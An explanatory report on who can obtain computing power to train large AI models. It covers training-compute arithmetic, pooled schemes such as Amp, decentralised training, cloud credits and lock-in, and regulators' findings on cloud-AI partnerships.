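# Who can train large AI models: pooled computing power, serverless platforms, compute credits and the oversight of large training runs

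## What training a large model takes and how developers obtain computing power

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The largest models need so much of it that only a handful of companies can pay for the chips, buildings and electricity. Everyone else who wants to train a large model (universities, start-ups, smaller companies, many governments) has to rent compute, win it as a grant, share it or collect it from volunteers. Governments are also interested in compute as a way to steer AI, because chips are physical goods that can be counted and withheld. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe how states can track, subsidise or restrict access to chips for this purpose.

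### Chips, parameters and the stages of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text to predict what comes next. Training searches for good values for those numbers. The computer works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a prediction (the forward pass), then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve that prediction (the backward pass). Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, points out that these steps use surprisingly simple arithmetic. Training is expensive because it requires so many calculations. Developers keep paying for more because, over the past decade, more computation and more data have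 regularly produced more capable models, an empirical pattern they call a scaling law.

Developers do this arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of multiplications at once, or on equivalents such as Google's TPUs. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, and it is the usual unit for renting chips and for many grants.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Post-training then adapts the model, and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, and the training software adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce output.

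The stages can differ greatly in how much computing power they need. *EngGPT2* (2026) documents a model whose pre-training took roughly 235,000 GPU-hours and whose post-training took about 4,000. This difference makes open-weight models important to small developers. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model, run it and adapt it, so a team that starts from one only has to do the post-training, because the original developer has already done the pre-training.

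### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers count the total work of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed: operations per second.) A rule of thumb gives the total from two facts about a model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as many, or four, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). For the rule itself, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) cites two well-known papers on scaling, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann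 and colleagues (2022).

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, applies the rule to INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained on machines on several continents. Multiplying the model's ten billion parameters by one trillion tokens and then by six gives 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The six is an approximation; *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from training, gives a typical range of 5 to 8. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, N usually counts only the active parameters, as in *UberWeb* (2026). A model can therefore be very large on disk but need fairly little computing power to train.

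Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation because the model generates the answers it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes a method in which generating a token takes two operations per parameter, checking it against a fixed reference model takes two more, and learning from it takes the usual six. The total is ten, or eight without the reference model.

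### From operations to chips, hours and money

Take a run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what a model with 70 billion parameters would need in order to learn from six trillion tokens. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that serves as a common yardstick for compute, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. No run keeps it there, because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another. If 40% of the peak goes into useful arithmetic, one H100 does

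10¹⁵ × 3,600 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour

and the run needs about 1.7 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would finish it in some 72 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, a round number for the sake of the sum, the bill comes to about $3.5 million.

The cost depends heavily on the assumptions. The peak speed of 10¹⁵ is for 16-bit numbers; with 8-bit numbers the same chip runs about twice as fast. Assuming 40% of peak is somewhat generous. The EngGPT2 run reached 21% in pre-training, on the older A100 chip, and well under 10% in post-training, where the chips spend much of their time generating text and synchronising. Epoch AI assumes 30% when it estimates the training speed of one of Microsoft's newest data centres. At 21%, the example run would take 3.3 million GPU-hours and cost nearly twice as much as at 40%.

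The sum also covers only one successful run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that large laboratories spend heavily on experiments to find a good training recipe before they commit to a long run. Their total spending is far larger than the sum in the example. An estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026 alone.

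### The scale of known training runs

Recent training runs span almost five powers of ten in total computation. Pluralis-8B, the subject of *Agora* (2026), is near the bottom of this range, with 8.6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. Our World in Data's highest estimate in December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last column below converts each total into H100-hours at 40% utilisation, regardless of which chips the developer used.

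| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure | Equivalent H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 6ND, from the size and tokens in *Agora* | 18,000 |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10²² | Measured chip speed and hours, *EngGPT2* | 40,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 6ND, Epoch AI | 42,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6ND, *UberWeb* | 1.2 million |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate, Bhatia | 15 million |
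| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, Epoch AI | 350 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, Our World in Data | 650 million |

According to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost about $35 billion. A site of that size would need close to 40 days to supply the total compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. The $3.5 million example run uses less than a three-hundredth of that total. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

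The first four rows are based on facts that developers published, while the last three are outside estimates of varying quality. When a company does not publish its numbers, Epoch AI works from hardware, cost or even the model's test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the margins of error as a factor of 3 either way for a "confident" estimate, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, many of them among the newest leading models. An undisclosed run may well have used more compute than GPT-6 Astra's. Developers can meet the disclosure standard in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) by giving the final run's compute to one significant figure, but Bhatia notes that the big AI companies do not publish the details of how they train.

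### Routes to compute

*What Carries Forward?* also lists disclosure of who supplied the compute. Its three examples of a supplier are a developer with its own cluster, a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, and a national supercomputer. Developers also get access to chips in other ways.

- Ownership means buying the chips and the site to run them, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a campus that draws one gigawatt at about $41 billion.
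- Under a multi-year contract, a developer reserves a large block of chips, or leases a whole data centre, from the company that owns it.
- With hourly rental, a customer hires machines from a cloud company by the GPU-hour and runs its own software on them.
- A serverless platform runs or fine-tunes a model on demand and bills for the use, so the customer never manages a machine.
- Through credits and grants, a cloud company, an AI developer or a public body gives away or discounts a set amount of compute or model use.
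- In a pool, several owners put their chips under one scheduler, or several buyers purchase under one contract, and they divide the use between them.
- Volunteers lend a project their own hardware over the internet, as the owners of 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, did for Pluralis-8B over 40 days.

The ways of obtaining computing power overlap, and the user of a chip is often not its owner. A start-up on free credits and a laboratory on a long lease may well be using the same building. Even large technology companies now combine these methods. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and over four times as much in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026, more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow. They have therefore turned to leases, joint ventures and private credit, which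 leave outside investors owning buildings and equipment that the technology companies use. The same five companies held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

### Distributed and decentralised training

A large run uses many chips at once. In one common arrangement, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, works through its own share of the data and then exchanges updates with the other groups so that the copies stay in step. The exchange needs very fast links, which is why developers have traditionally put all the chips in one data centre. Newer low-communication methods let distant machines train one model while exchanging far less data. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, separate two uses of them:

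- Distributed training runs across several physically distant pools of compute, and one central entity coordinates it.
- Decentralised training runs on compute that a community contributes, without a central coordinating entity.

Developers distribute training mainly to get enough electricity. The largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025, about as much as 80,000 households use, and that much power is easier to find at several sites than at one. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. The people behind decentralised projects instead want a model that its contributors own and that can rival those of the big companies.

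The distinction between "distributed" and "decentralized" training is unclear for several reasons. Engineers have long called any run on more than one GPU "distributed", which now describes the training of every large model. Both kinds of training depend on the same technical advances. Writers also use the terms interchangeably. Epoch AI, for example, uses "decentralized" both for a large technology company linking its own gigawatt data centres and for thousands of people pooling spare machines.

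Most projects that call themselves "decentralised" still have some sort of centre, such as a server that merges everyone's updates or an organisation that assigns the work and decides who may join. Kryś and colleagues class INTELLECT-1 as decentralised, although only approved participants could take part. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter run, was also restricted to approved participants, whereas *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a run that anyone could join. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues found no training protocol that was fully decentralised, so their strict definition describes a goal. In ordinary use the word covers any run on hardware from many independent parties, and one has to check who, if anyone, coordinates each project. A regulator would also need to know this, because a distributed run has a company behind it that can be ordered to stop.

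### The questions in dispute

People disagree about whether the gains from spreading compute through rental, credits or pools go to developers who could not otherwise afford to train their models or to the few companies whose chips they use. It is also unclear how much scattered hardware can do. The runs trained over the internet that Epoch AI surveyed in late 2025 had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, but their scale had been growing about 20-fold a year. A credit grant of 10,000 H100-hours provides 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than any run in the table used, but it is more than twice the GPU-hours used for all of EngGPT2's post-training.

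Two further disputes concern oversight. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it is unclear how much it can learn from that about what the customer is training. It is also unclear whether a legal limit in FLOP would be effective if a developer can split a run among several providers or reach the same capability with less compute than before.

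## The case for pooling and sharing computing power

A few technology companies hold most of the world's AI compute, and people who want to spread it more widely propose different ways to do it. Anjney Midha, an early investor in Anthropic, left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to found Amp, which buys data-centre capacity and shares it among smaller AI developers. The start-ups Pluralis, Gensyn, Prime Intellect and Nous Research want to train models on hardware that many independent owners contribute. Advocates of public compute want governments to supply chips to universities and others who work for the public benefit.

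Their arguments also differ, and one can accept any of them while rejecting the rest. Midha argues mainly that many chips sit idle and that small buyers get better terms when they buy together. Advocates of public compute argue that science needs it, and the decentralised training companies argue that leaving AI to a few firms is dangerous.

### Idle chips

A cluster wastes chips when they have no job, or when they have one but spend much of their time waiting for data. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, Midha says that Google treated 95% node allocation (the share of machines with work to do) as an outage. Midha puts the best results today for model FLOPs utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic, at 60% to 70%. Many runs fall far short of that. Latent Space gives about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 46% for Google's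 PaLM.

Smaller developers must sign big, long contracts for chips even though their demand is uneven, especially during training, according to Odd Lots' *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute*. This is partly why they leave chips idle. A laboratory that wants 1,000 chips for its busiest week may have to pay for 1,000 all year. Amp estimates that 30% to 40% of the computing power inside independent AI laboratories sits idle, according to *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*, an article in the newsletter Sources.

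National Compute, the name under which Midha's project launched in October 2026, makes a starker claim: data centres with a single tenant average under 15% net utilisation. The figure comes from an organisation that sells the remedy. It does fit the other numbers if "net" means the two measures multiplied together. Suppose that 65% of the chips have work and that they run at 21% of peak speed:

0.65 × 0.21 ≈ 14%

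Pooling would mainly increase the share of chips in use. Raising that share from 65% to 95% would increase overall utilization from 14% to only 20%. Most of the remaining gap comes from slow memory, network delays and inefficient software within each job, which need better engineering regardless of who controls the chips.

### How a pool works

Amp was founded in January 2026. By May it had raised more than $1.3 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and cloud companies, according to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI 'grid'* (2026), a republished New York Times article. Amp's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026) describes the money as "committed", so Amp may not yet have had all of it. In the same document, Amp promised 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of the year. At its October launch, National Compute had 760 megawatts "connected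 or in sight" and a goal of 2 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity "in sight" is not yet running, so the 760 megawatts may not be comparable with Amp's 200.

Midha models the design on electricity grids. Factories once kept their own generators, which often ran at half capacity. A steel factory that needed most of its power at night and a shoe mill that needed it by day could share generators and keep them busier. Regional grids such as PJM, in the eastern United States, came to rely on a neutral operator that coordinates suppliers and users.

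In its version, Amp uses investors' money to reserve capacity from data-centre operators, and does not own the buildings or the chips. AI developers then join and contribute their own money. The Star reports that, in return, members may also give training data, the core code of their models, or work on a model that several members train together.

Each member has a guaranteed amount of compute, called its base load, and can request more when it starts a large job. The request goes to a scheduler, software that assigns jobs to machines. A scheduler of this kind needs as inputs the number of chips the job requires, the types it can run on, whether the chips must all be in one building, the deadline and how much the member will pay. It rules out the sites that do not fit, then picks the cheapest of the rest or puts the job in a queue. Amp's grid covers several clouds and several makes of chip,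 so there can be many options.

Midha favours a method that Google used internally to decide which jobs run first when too many compete for the same chips. Teams bid credits for their jobs, and a bid of ten goes ahead of a bid of five. Low-priority jobs can use spare chips, but the scheduler may interrupt them when a higher bid arrives. An interrupted training job can resume from its last saved copy of the model.

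Amp provides compute at cost to companies it invests in and resells any excess at "a modest profit", as Sources reported. This gives Amp a financial interest in who gets the chips. Midha says that the most enduring grid operators never owned assets. Amp owns no data centres, but its investment arm has put money into members such as Periodic Labs, a start-up that uses AI for scientific discovery. The other members have to trust that Periodic will not get priority in a shortage.

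Public pools tend to ration computing power by application. India's national compute portal automatically approves requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours a month and sends larger ones to a committee, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026). That allowance would have covered EngGPT2's post-training, but only about a fiftieth of its pre-training. The institution also criticises the portal as a closed system with fixed quotas, few types of chip and no standard open interface. These limits would make it hard for an outside scheduler to send jobs there.

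### A worked example

Four laboratories might each need 1,000 H100s for one week in four, to train a model, and 200 in the other three weeks. If each rents 1,000 chips for all four weeks, it uses 400 on average, or 40%. Each GPU-hour it uses costs the rent divided by the utilisation, which is $5 if the rent is $2 per GPU-hour.

If the four laboratories share a pool and take turns with their training runs, then in any week one of them needs 1,000 chips and the other three need 200 each, or 1,600 in total. A pool of 2,000 chips would meet this demand and leave 400 spare.

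| | Four separate contracts | One pool, runs in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Average number in use | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 80% |
| Each laboratory's bill for four weeks | $1.34 million | $0.67 million |
| Cost per useful GPU-hour | $5.00 | $2.50 |

The bill falls by half, before the operator's fee, because the laboratories schedule their busy weeks around one another. If each picked its busy week at random, two or more would be busy at once in about 26% of weeks, and the pool would run short. In a larger pool, with 40 such laboratories and 20,000 chips, random timing would cause a shortage in fewer than 3% of weeks, because individual peaks tend to average out.

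An ordinary cloud company also pools demand when it rents out machines by the hour. Any improvement Amp makes on that will be in supplying the large blocks of chips that small developers now get only on long contracts.

### Buying together

Pooling could help small developers even if none of them had idle chips to share. Liam Fedus, the chief executive of Periodic Labs, sees collective bargaining as the coalition's main value. Periodic would struggle to get enough compute alone, but data-centre operators take a buyer more seriously when it buys for many start-ups.

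Sellers value commitment as well as size. Mistral, a French AI developer and a member of Amp's grid, now sells large European companies access to data centres that it will build later. The buyers commit money for around five years and cannot leave early, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. A pool that wants good terms will probably have to make similar commitments, although its members join partly to avoid them. The operator would carry the risk, because it must still pay the data centres if members leave or rents fall. Midha equates 1.2 gigawatts with about $40 billion of cloud spending, some thirty times what Amp had raised by May. Loans or members' payments would have to cover the difference.

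Better bargaining does not add chips to the market either. In a shortage, other small buyers may lose what the members gain, and much of the money still goes to the companies that own the hardware.

### Research and public goods

Advocates of public compute are more concerned with work that markets do not pay for. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, argue that compute is becoming a vital input to public goods such as scientific knowledge, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. Universities receive little of the money their discoveries generate, so they cannot outbid companies for chips.

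Nagar and Eaves calculate that NAIRR, the US government's pilot programme for AI researchers, provides computing power equal to roughly 5,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need about two weeks to train a 70-billion-parameter model on six trillion tokens, and about 15 years to match the compute used for GPT-6 Astra.

Some governments and universities have therefore built their own pools. New York's universities share a computing centre through the consortium Empire AI, which expects efficiencies of scale that no single campus could reach. China is linking data centres and supercomputers into a national network that researchers can pay to use, much as they pay for water or electricity. It is doing so partly because American export controls limit its access to advanced chips.

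Research on AI itself also needs models that scientists can inspect. A researcher who sees only a commercial model's answers cannot tell whether an ability came from the data, the size of the model or the post-training. Finding out would require training several models that differ in a single respect and comparing them, with the parameters and data open to others. Few academics can afford this at a useful scale. Gensyn's *GPT@home* quotes Joe Spisak of Meta on university researchers who have great ideas but cannot test them at the required scale. Midha adds that companies hoard what they learn, and believes that Google DeepMind holds papers back for six months so that its business staff can block any of commercial interest.

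Conditions of access matter more than cheap chips for producing open models, because a start-up can train a closed model on a public machine. EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputer programme, admits companies only if they commit to publishing their results. The Takshashila Institution criticises India's portal for not requiring users to share theirs.

### Control by a few companies

The most ambitious argument for pooling compute is political. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, expects the best model to win nearly all the users and more compute to keep producing better models. If both happen, whoever has the most chips would win the market. Gensyn asks whether people are comfortable with one or two companies controlling all the leading systems. Such companies could decide what the models refuse to do, who may use them and at what price. Long describes Pluralis's answer as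 an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor. If many contributors train and govern a model together, no single company can cut off access, but it may also be difficult for anyone to correct or recall the model.

Midha disagrees with the forecast about the market and expects a wide range of models, each suited to particular uses. Amp's pool would also do little to address the concern that Pluralis and Gensyn raise. Members get more computing time, but the same kinds of company still own the chips and can decline to renew a contract.

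Decentralised projects have to find their hardware elsewhere, and volunteers have never supplied enough of it. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 exaFLOPS (2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) during the pandemic, with two million devices. By Gensyn's figures, that is less than half the peak speed of the cluster that trained GPT-4. Long therefore suggests paying people who contribute hardware. Bitcoin pays people to run machines, and in 2022 those machines drew about 17 gigawatts on average, some 70 times the 240 megawatts needed for all the H100 chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024.

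The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker than it looks because miners mostly use specialised chips that cannot train a model. Their 17 gigawatts show how much hardware payments can attract, not how much is available for AI. The miners' lead in power has also shrunk as AI companies have built larger sites, and is now 17-fold over a single one-gigawatt campus.

### When everyone needs chips at once

The steel factory and the shoe mill could share generators because they were busy at different hours. AI developers may need extra chips at the same time, since their demand often rises for the same reasons, such as a rival's new model or a sudden rise in AI use. Midha had expected Amp to have plenty of spare capacity by the end of 2026, but said in the Latent Space interview that it was "all gone" and that founders were texting to ask for machines.

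In the worked example, the pool has 2,000 chips. If all four laboratories start their runs in the same week, each gets 500 instead of 1,000, and a one-week run takes at least two weeks. The savings disappear if the members respond by renting their own chips again.

Midha's reply is to guarantee the base load, interrupt less urgent work and recruit members with different patterns of demand. This should work well for differences that last hours or days. A company that serves the public is busiest when its users are awake, and a training run can use the same chips at night. This approach will not help much in a general shortage that lasts for months. Midha estimates that members will need roughly 6 gigawatts of capacity for their peaks over the next four years, on top of a constant 1.2 gigawatts. National Compute's goal for 2030 is a total of 2 gigawatts. Unless the members' peaks fall at very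 different times, the pool will have to buy much more capacity from outside, probably when everyone else is buying too.

### Large runs and adjacent chips

Spare chips are also less useful when they are far apart, because data-parallel training needs fast links. Gensyn calculates that, for a small model with one billion parameters, each machine has to send two gigabytes after each step, which takes 16 seconds over a connection of one gigabit a second. The same transfer takes 0.03 seconds at about 500 gigabits a second, the speed Long gives for links inside a data centre. Chips that finish their arithmetic in a second or two would be idle most of the time if they were connected over the internet.

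Compute therefore does not flow as freely as electricity. CoreWeave's co-founder argued in Odd Lots' *How CoreWeave Sees the Market for Compute Right Now* (2026) that one GPU-hour cannot simply replace another, and Midha agrees that moving work between clouds is very hard today. Low-communication training methods reduce the problem, and one from Google needs about 500 times less communication between machines. A pool does not need these methods for most jobs, because the scheduler can place a large run in a single data centre and send smaller jobs (fine-tuning, experiments, inference) to whatever chips are free elsewhere.

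This solution leaves some chips idle, because the scheduler has to clear a site before starting a run on 10,000 adjacent chips, and the chips already freed must wait for the last small jobs to finish. Someone also has to decide that one run deserves so much of the pool. The host of the Latent Space interview recalled the criticism that Google missed the opportunity OpenAI took with GPT because its internal credit market spread chips across many teams when the company needed to put them behind one project. Independent companies sharing a pool would find that decision even harder, because the members who give up their chips may compete with the one that gets them.

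## The case that credits and rented computing power strengthen the suppliers

A pool such as National Compute still rents its chips from a supplier, and so does a start-up that trains on free credits. Critics argue that cheap access on a supplier's terms makes customers more dependent on that supplier. A young company builds its product on one provider's machines, and by the time the discount ends, leaving costs more than staying. The supplier gains a paying customer and sometimes a share in the customer's business.

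### Who owns the chips

Five companies, known as the hyperscalers, own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google owns the most. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in its own TPUs. The other four (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rely mostly on Nvidia, which also depends on their business. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

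Most of the best-known AI developers own very little computing power. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialised cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, not the laboratory. By Epoch AI's rough estimate of use, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the use of the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation.

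The 71% is a share of ownership, not of the rental market. Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's compute, and other Google products use some of the rest. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled its data, so its chips were not for rent. A start-up that wants to rent computing power therefore has fewer large suppliers to choose from than there are large owners.

### From free credits to a paying customer

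The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, investigated the cloud market for almost two years. Its provisional report, *Cloud Infrastructure Services* (2025), says that the provider and the customer agree the amount of credits in advance, and that any credits unused by the deadline expire.

While the credits last, the customer stores its data with the provider, writes software around the provider's databases and security tools, and hires people who know these products. When the credits run out, the customer starts to pay. To leave, it has to rewrite some of that software, retrain its staff and perhaps pay an egress fee, a charge for moving data out.

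Suppose a start-up spends $50,000 a month on cloud computing and a rival provider offers the same service for 10% less. Moving would save $5,000 a month. If the move takes $100,000 of engineers' time, the start-up needs 20 months to recover the money, and if it isn't sure of surviving that long, it will probably stay. Its current provider can then keep the business while charging more than the rival.

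Smaller cloud providers say they cannot match the credits that large providers offer. Civo, a British provider, told the CMA that one large cloud company had offered a small rival's customer three years of free compute to switch. In its response to the provisional report, Civo called credits "the Trojan Horse to vendor lock-in". The French company OVHcloud accepted that credits can do some good, but argued that they draw start-ups to one provider early and that the barriers to leaving appear later.

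The cost of leaving a cloud provider depends on what the customer does. The text for a training run of six trillion tokens takes up about 24 terabytes, at four bytes a token. If the provider charges an egress fee of $0.09 a gigabyte, moving that text out would cost about $2,200, which is trivial compared with the $3.5 million cost of a run. A company with ten petabytes of video would pay $900,000 at the same rate. For a developer that mainly trains language models, the larger obstacle is likely to be software tuned to one provider's chips and network, especially if the provider designed the chips itself.

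Start-ups like credits. The research firm Jigsaw interviewed cloud customers for the CMA and found that many young companies took credits from several providers. One had used IBM for six months and then moved to Google, which offered $300,000 in credits over two years. Some never intended to stay once the credits ended. The communications regulator Ofcom had found that discounts for committing to a level of spending were worth ten to fifteen times as much as credits.

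The CMA decided that credits were not harming competition "at present", though they could if their value grew or their scope changed. The interviews with start-ups support the finding on present harm, but they are weaker evidence against OVHcloud's argument. A company in its first two years has little to move, and the interviews provide little evidence about whether it could still leave in its fifth.

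### Investment that comes back as cloud revenue

The largest AI developers get their compute through partnerships in which the cloud company is also an investor. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its legal powers to obtain internal documents on three of these partnerships. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), compares the publicly reported investments with what the developers promised to spend with their investors.

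| Partnership | Reported investment | Developer's reported cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to the last $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

FTC staff call this "circular spending". In September 2023, for example, Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment in it. If supplying a dollar's worth of cloud services costs Amazon 60 cents, Amazon pays out $4 billion, gets $4 billion back as revenue and spends $2.4 billion on providing the service. Its stake in Anthropic has then cost it $2.4 billion, while an investor without a cloud business would have paid $4 billion for the same stake.

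That advantage depends on Amazon having spare machines. If it could have rented them to others at full price, it gave up $4 billion in other revenue and did not get the shares cheaply. Microsoft and Amazon both told investors in 2024 that they had less AI capacity than customers wanted, so the advantage then was probably smaller than the sum suggests. The commitment still made it less risky for them to build more capacity. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the infrastructure or use it itself if its partner could not pay.

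At least one of the cloud companies has maintained publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate decisions. The documents suggest that the two were linked. One company, for example, listed the large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership.

The investors got more than revenue. Their rights varied from one partnership to another, and the published report leaves out many details as confidential, but FTC staff found these terms in at least one contract or set of documents:

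- The cloud company receives a share of the developer's revenue as well as equity.
- The developer may not release a new model through its own service before the partner's cloud has it.
- The cloud company sees the developer's revenue and customer numbers, which help it plan its own data centres and chips.
- The cloud company may use the output of the developer's models, and one planned to train its own models on it.

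The developers received large discounts, technical help and a route to the cloud companies' business customers. Some of these benefits may have reduced smaller developers' access to computing power. One cloud company wrote in an internal document in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed "bursts of GPU capacity" but could not sign long contracts. Another internal document included a complaint that a few large customers on steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and linked this to hoarding.

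### What the regulators found and what followed

FTC staff studied three partnerships using information up to September 2024 and listed three areas to watch: access to compute and talent, switching costs, and cloud companies' access to sensitive information. They were not trying to establish whether anyone had broken the law, and they made no such finding. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the agency's press release that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* concluded that the study had found nothing disturbing. Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

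The study is good evidence of what the contracts contained but much weaker evidence of their effects, because staff did not collect evidence from competing cloud providers or from developers outside the partnerships. It did not require anyone to change a contract, but one of the terms that worried staff has since loosened. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in the arrangement staff described, and OpenAI now rents from at least two other companies.

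The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (July 2025), a summary of its final decision, concludes that competition in the market is not working well. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, and Google had 5% to 10%. Both Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. The CMA calculated that if the lack of competition raised prices by 5%, UK customers would be paying about £500 million a year too much.

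These findings concern cloud services in general, and most cloud customers do not train models. The CMA judged that AI had not yet materially changed competition between clouds, partly because few customers rented AI chips by the hour, and those who did were mainly model developers. It also cleared committed-spend agreements in their current form, since rival providers could compete against them profitably. The decision therefore supports the claim that cloud customers find it hard to leave, but not the narrower claim that credits or spending commitments keep them from leaving.

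The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board consider designating Microsoft and AWS as having "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on each company. The board chose a milder approach for cloud. According to the CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026), the two companies agreed in March 2026 to drop egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who switch, and to lower them for customers who use several clouds. They also promised direct connections between their data centres.

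Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that this was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". Simon Hansford of Civo objected that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. The CMA appears to have been only partly satisfied. In October 2026 it said that further steps could improve customers' choice of cloud, and in November it asked cloud developers for evidence on access management and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). The CMA's only formal proposal so far is to designate Microsoft for its business software, whose licensing terms make it more expensive to use on rival clouds.

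### Nvidia's credit support

Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of these companies, and since July 2026 it has also helped finance some of their smaller competitors. Nvidia says it does this because young AI companies could not get financing for compute even when they were willing to sign long contracts.

Under the scheme, Nvidia provides "credit support" to an AI cloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The cloud buys Nvidia hardware and rents it to start-ups and other customers. Nvidia earns its usual revenue on the hardware, plus a share of what the cloud earns from it. The announcement does not explain the credit support in detail. In ordinary finance, the term means that a stronger company backs a weaker one's debt, for example by promising to pay the lender if the borrower cannot.

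*Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the clouds as giving up a share of revenue instead of paying the full cost upfront. Nvidia itself describes less generous terms, in which the clouds pay the revenue share on top of the normal price of the chips. The cloud would therefore benefit through lower borrowing costs. If a cloud borrows $1 billion for chips, and lenders charge 9% interest with Nvidia's support instead of 14% without it, the cloud saves $50 million a year. If the chips bring in $400 million a year and Nvidia takes a tenth, the cloud pays $40 million a year for that saving. A cloud that lenders had refused gains much more, because without the support it would have no chips to rent out.

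Sharon AI, one of the first two partners, is installing up to 40,000 chips, and Firmus plans a campus in Indonesia with up to 170,000. If each chip matches about two and a half H100s, the two projects would equal around 3% of the AI compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025. That is much less than the hyperscalers have, but a lot for the start-ups that would rent it.

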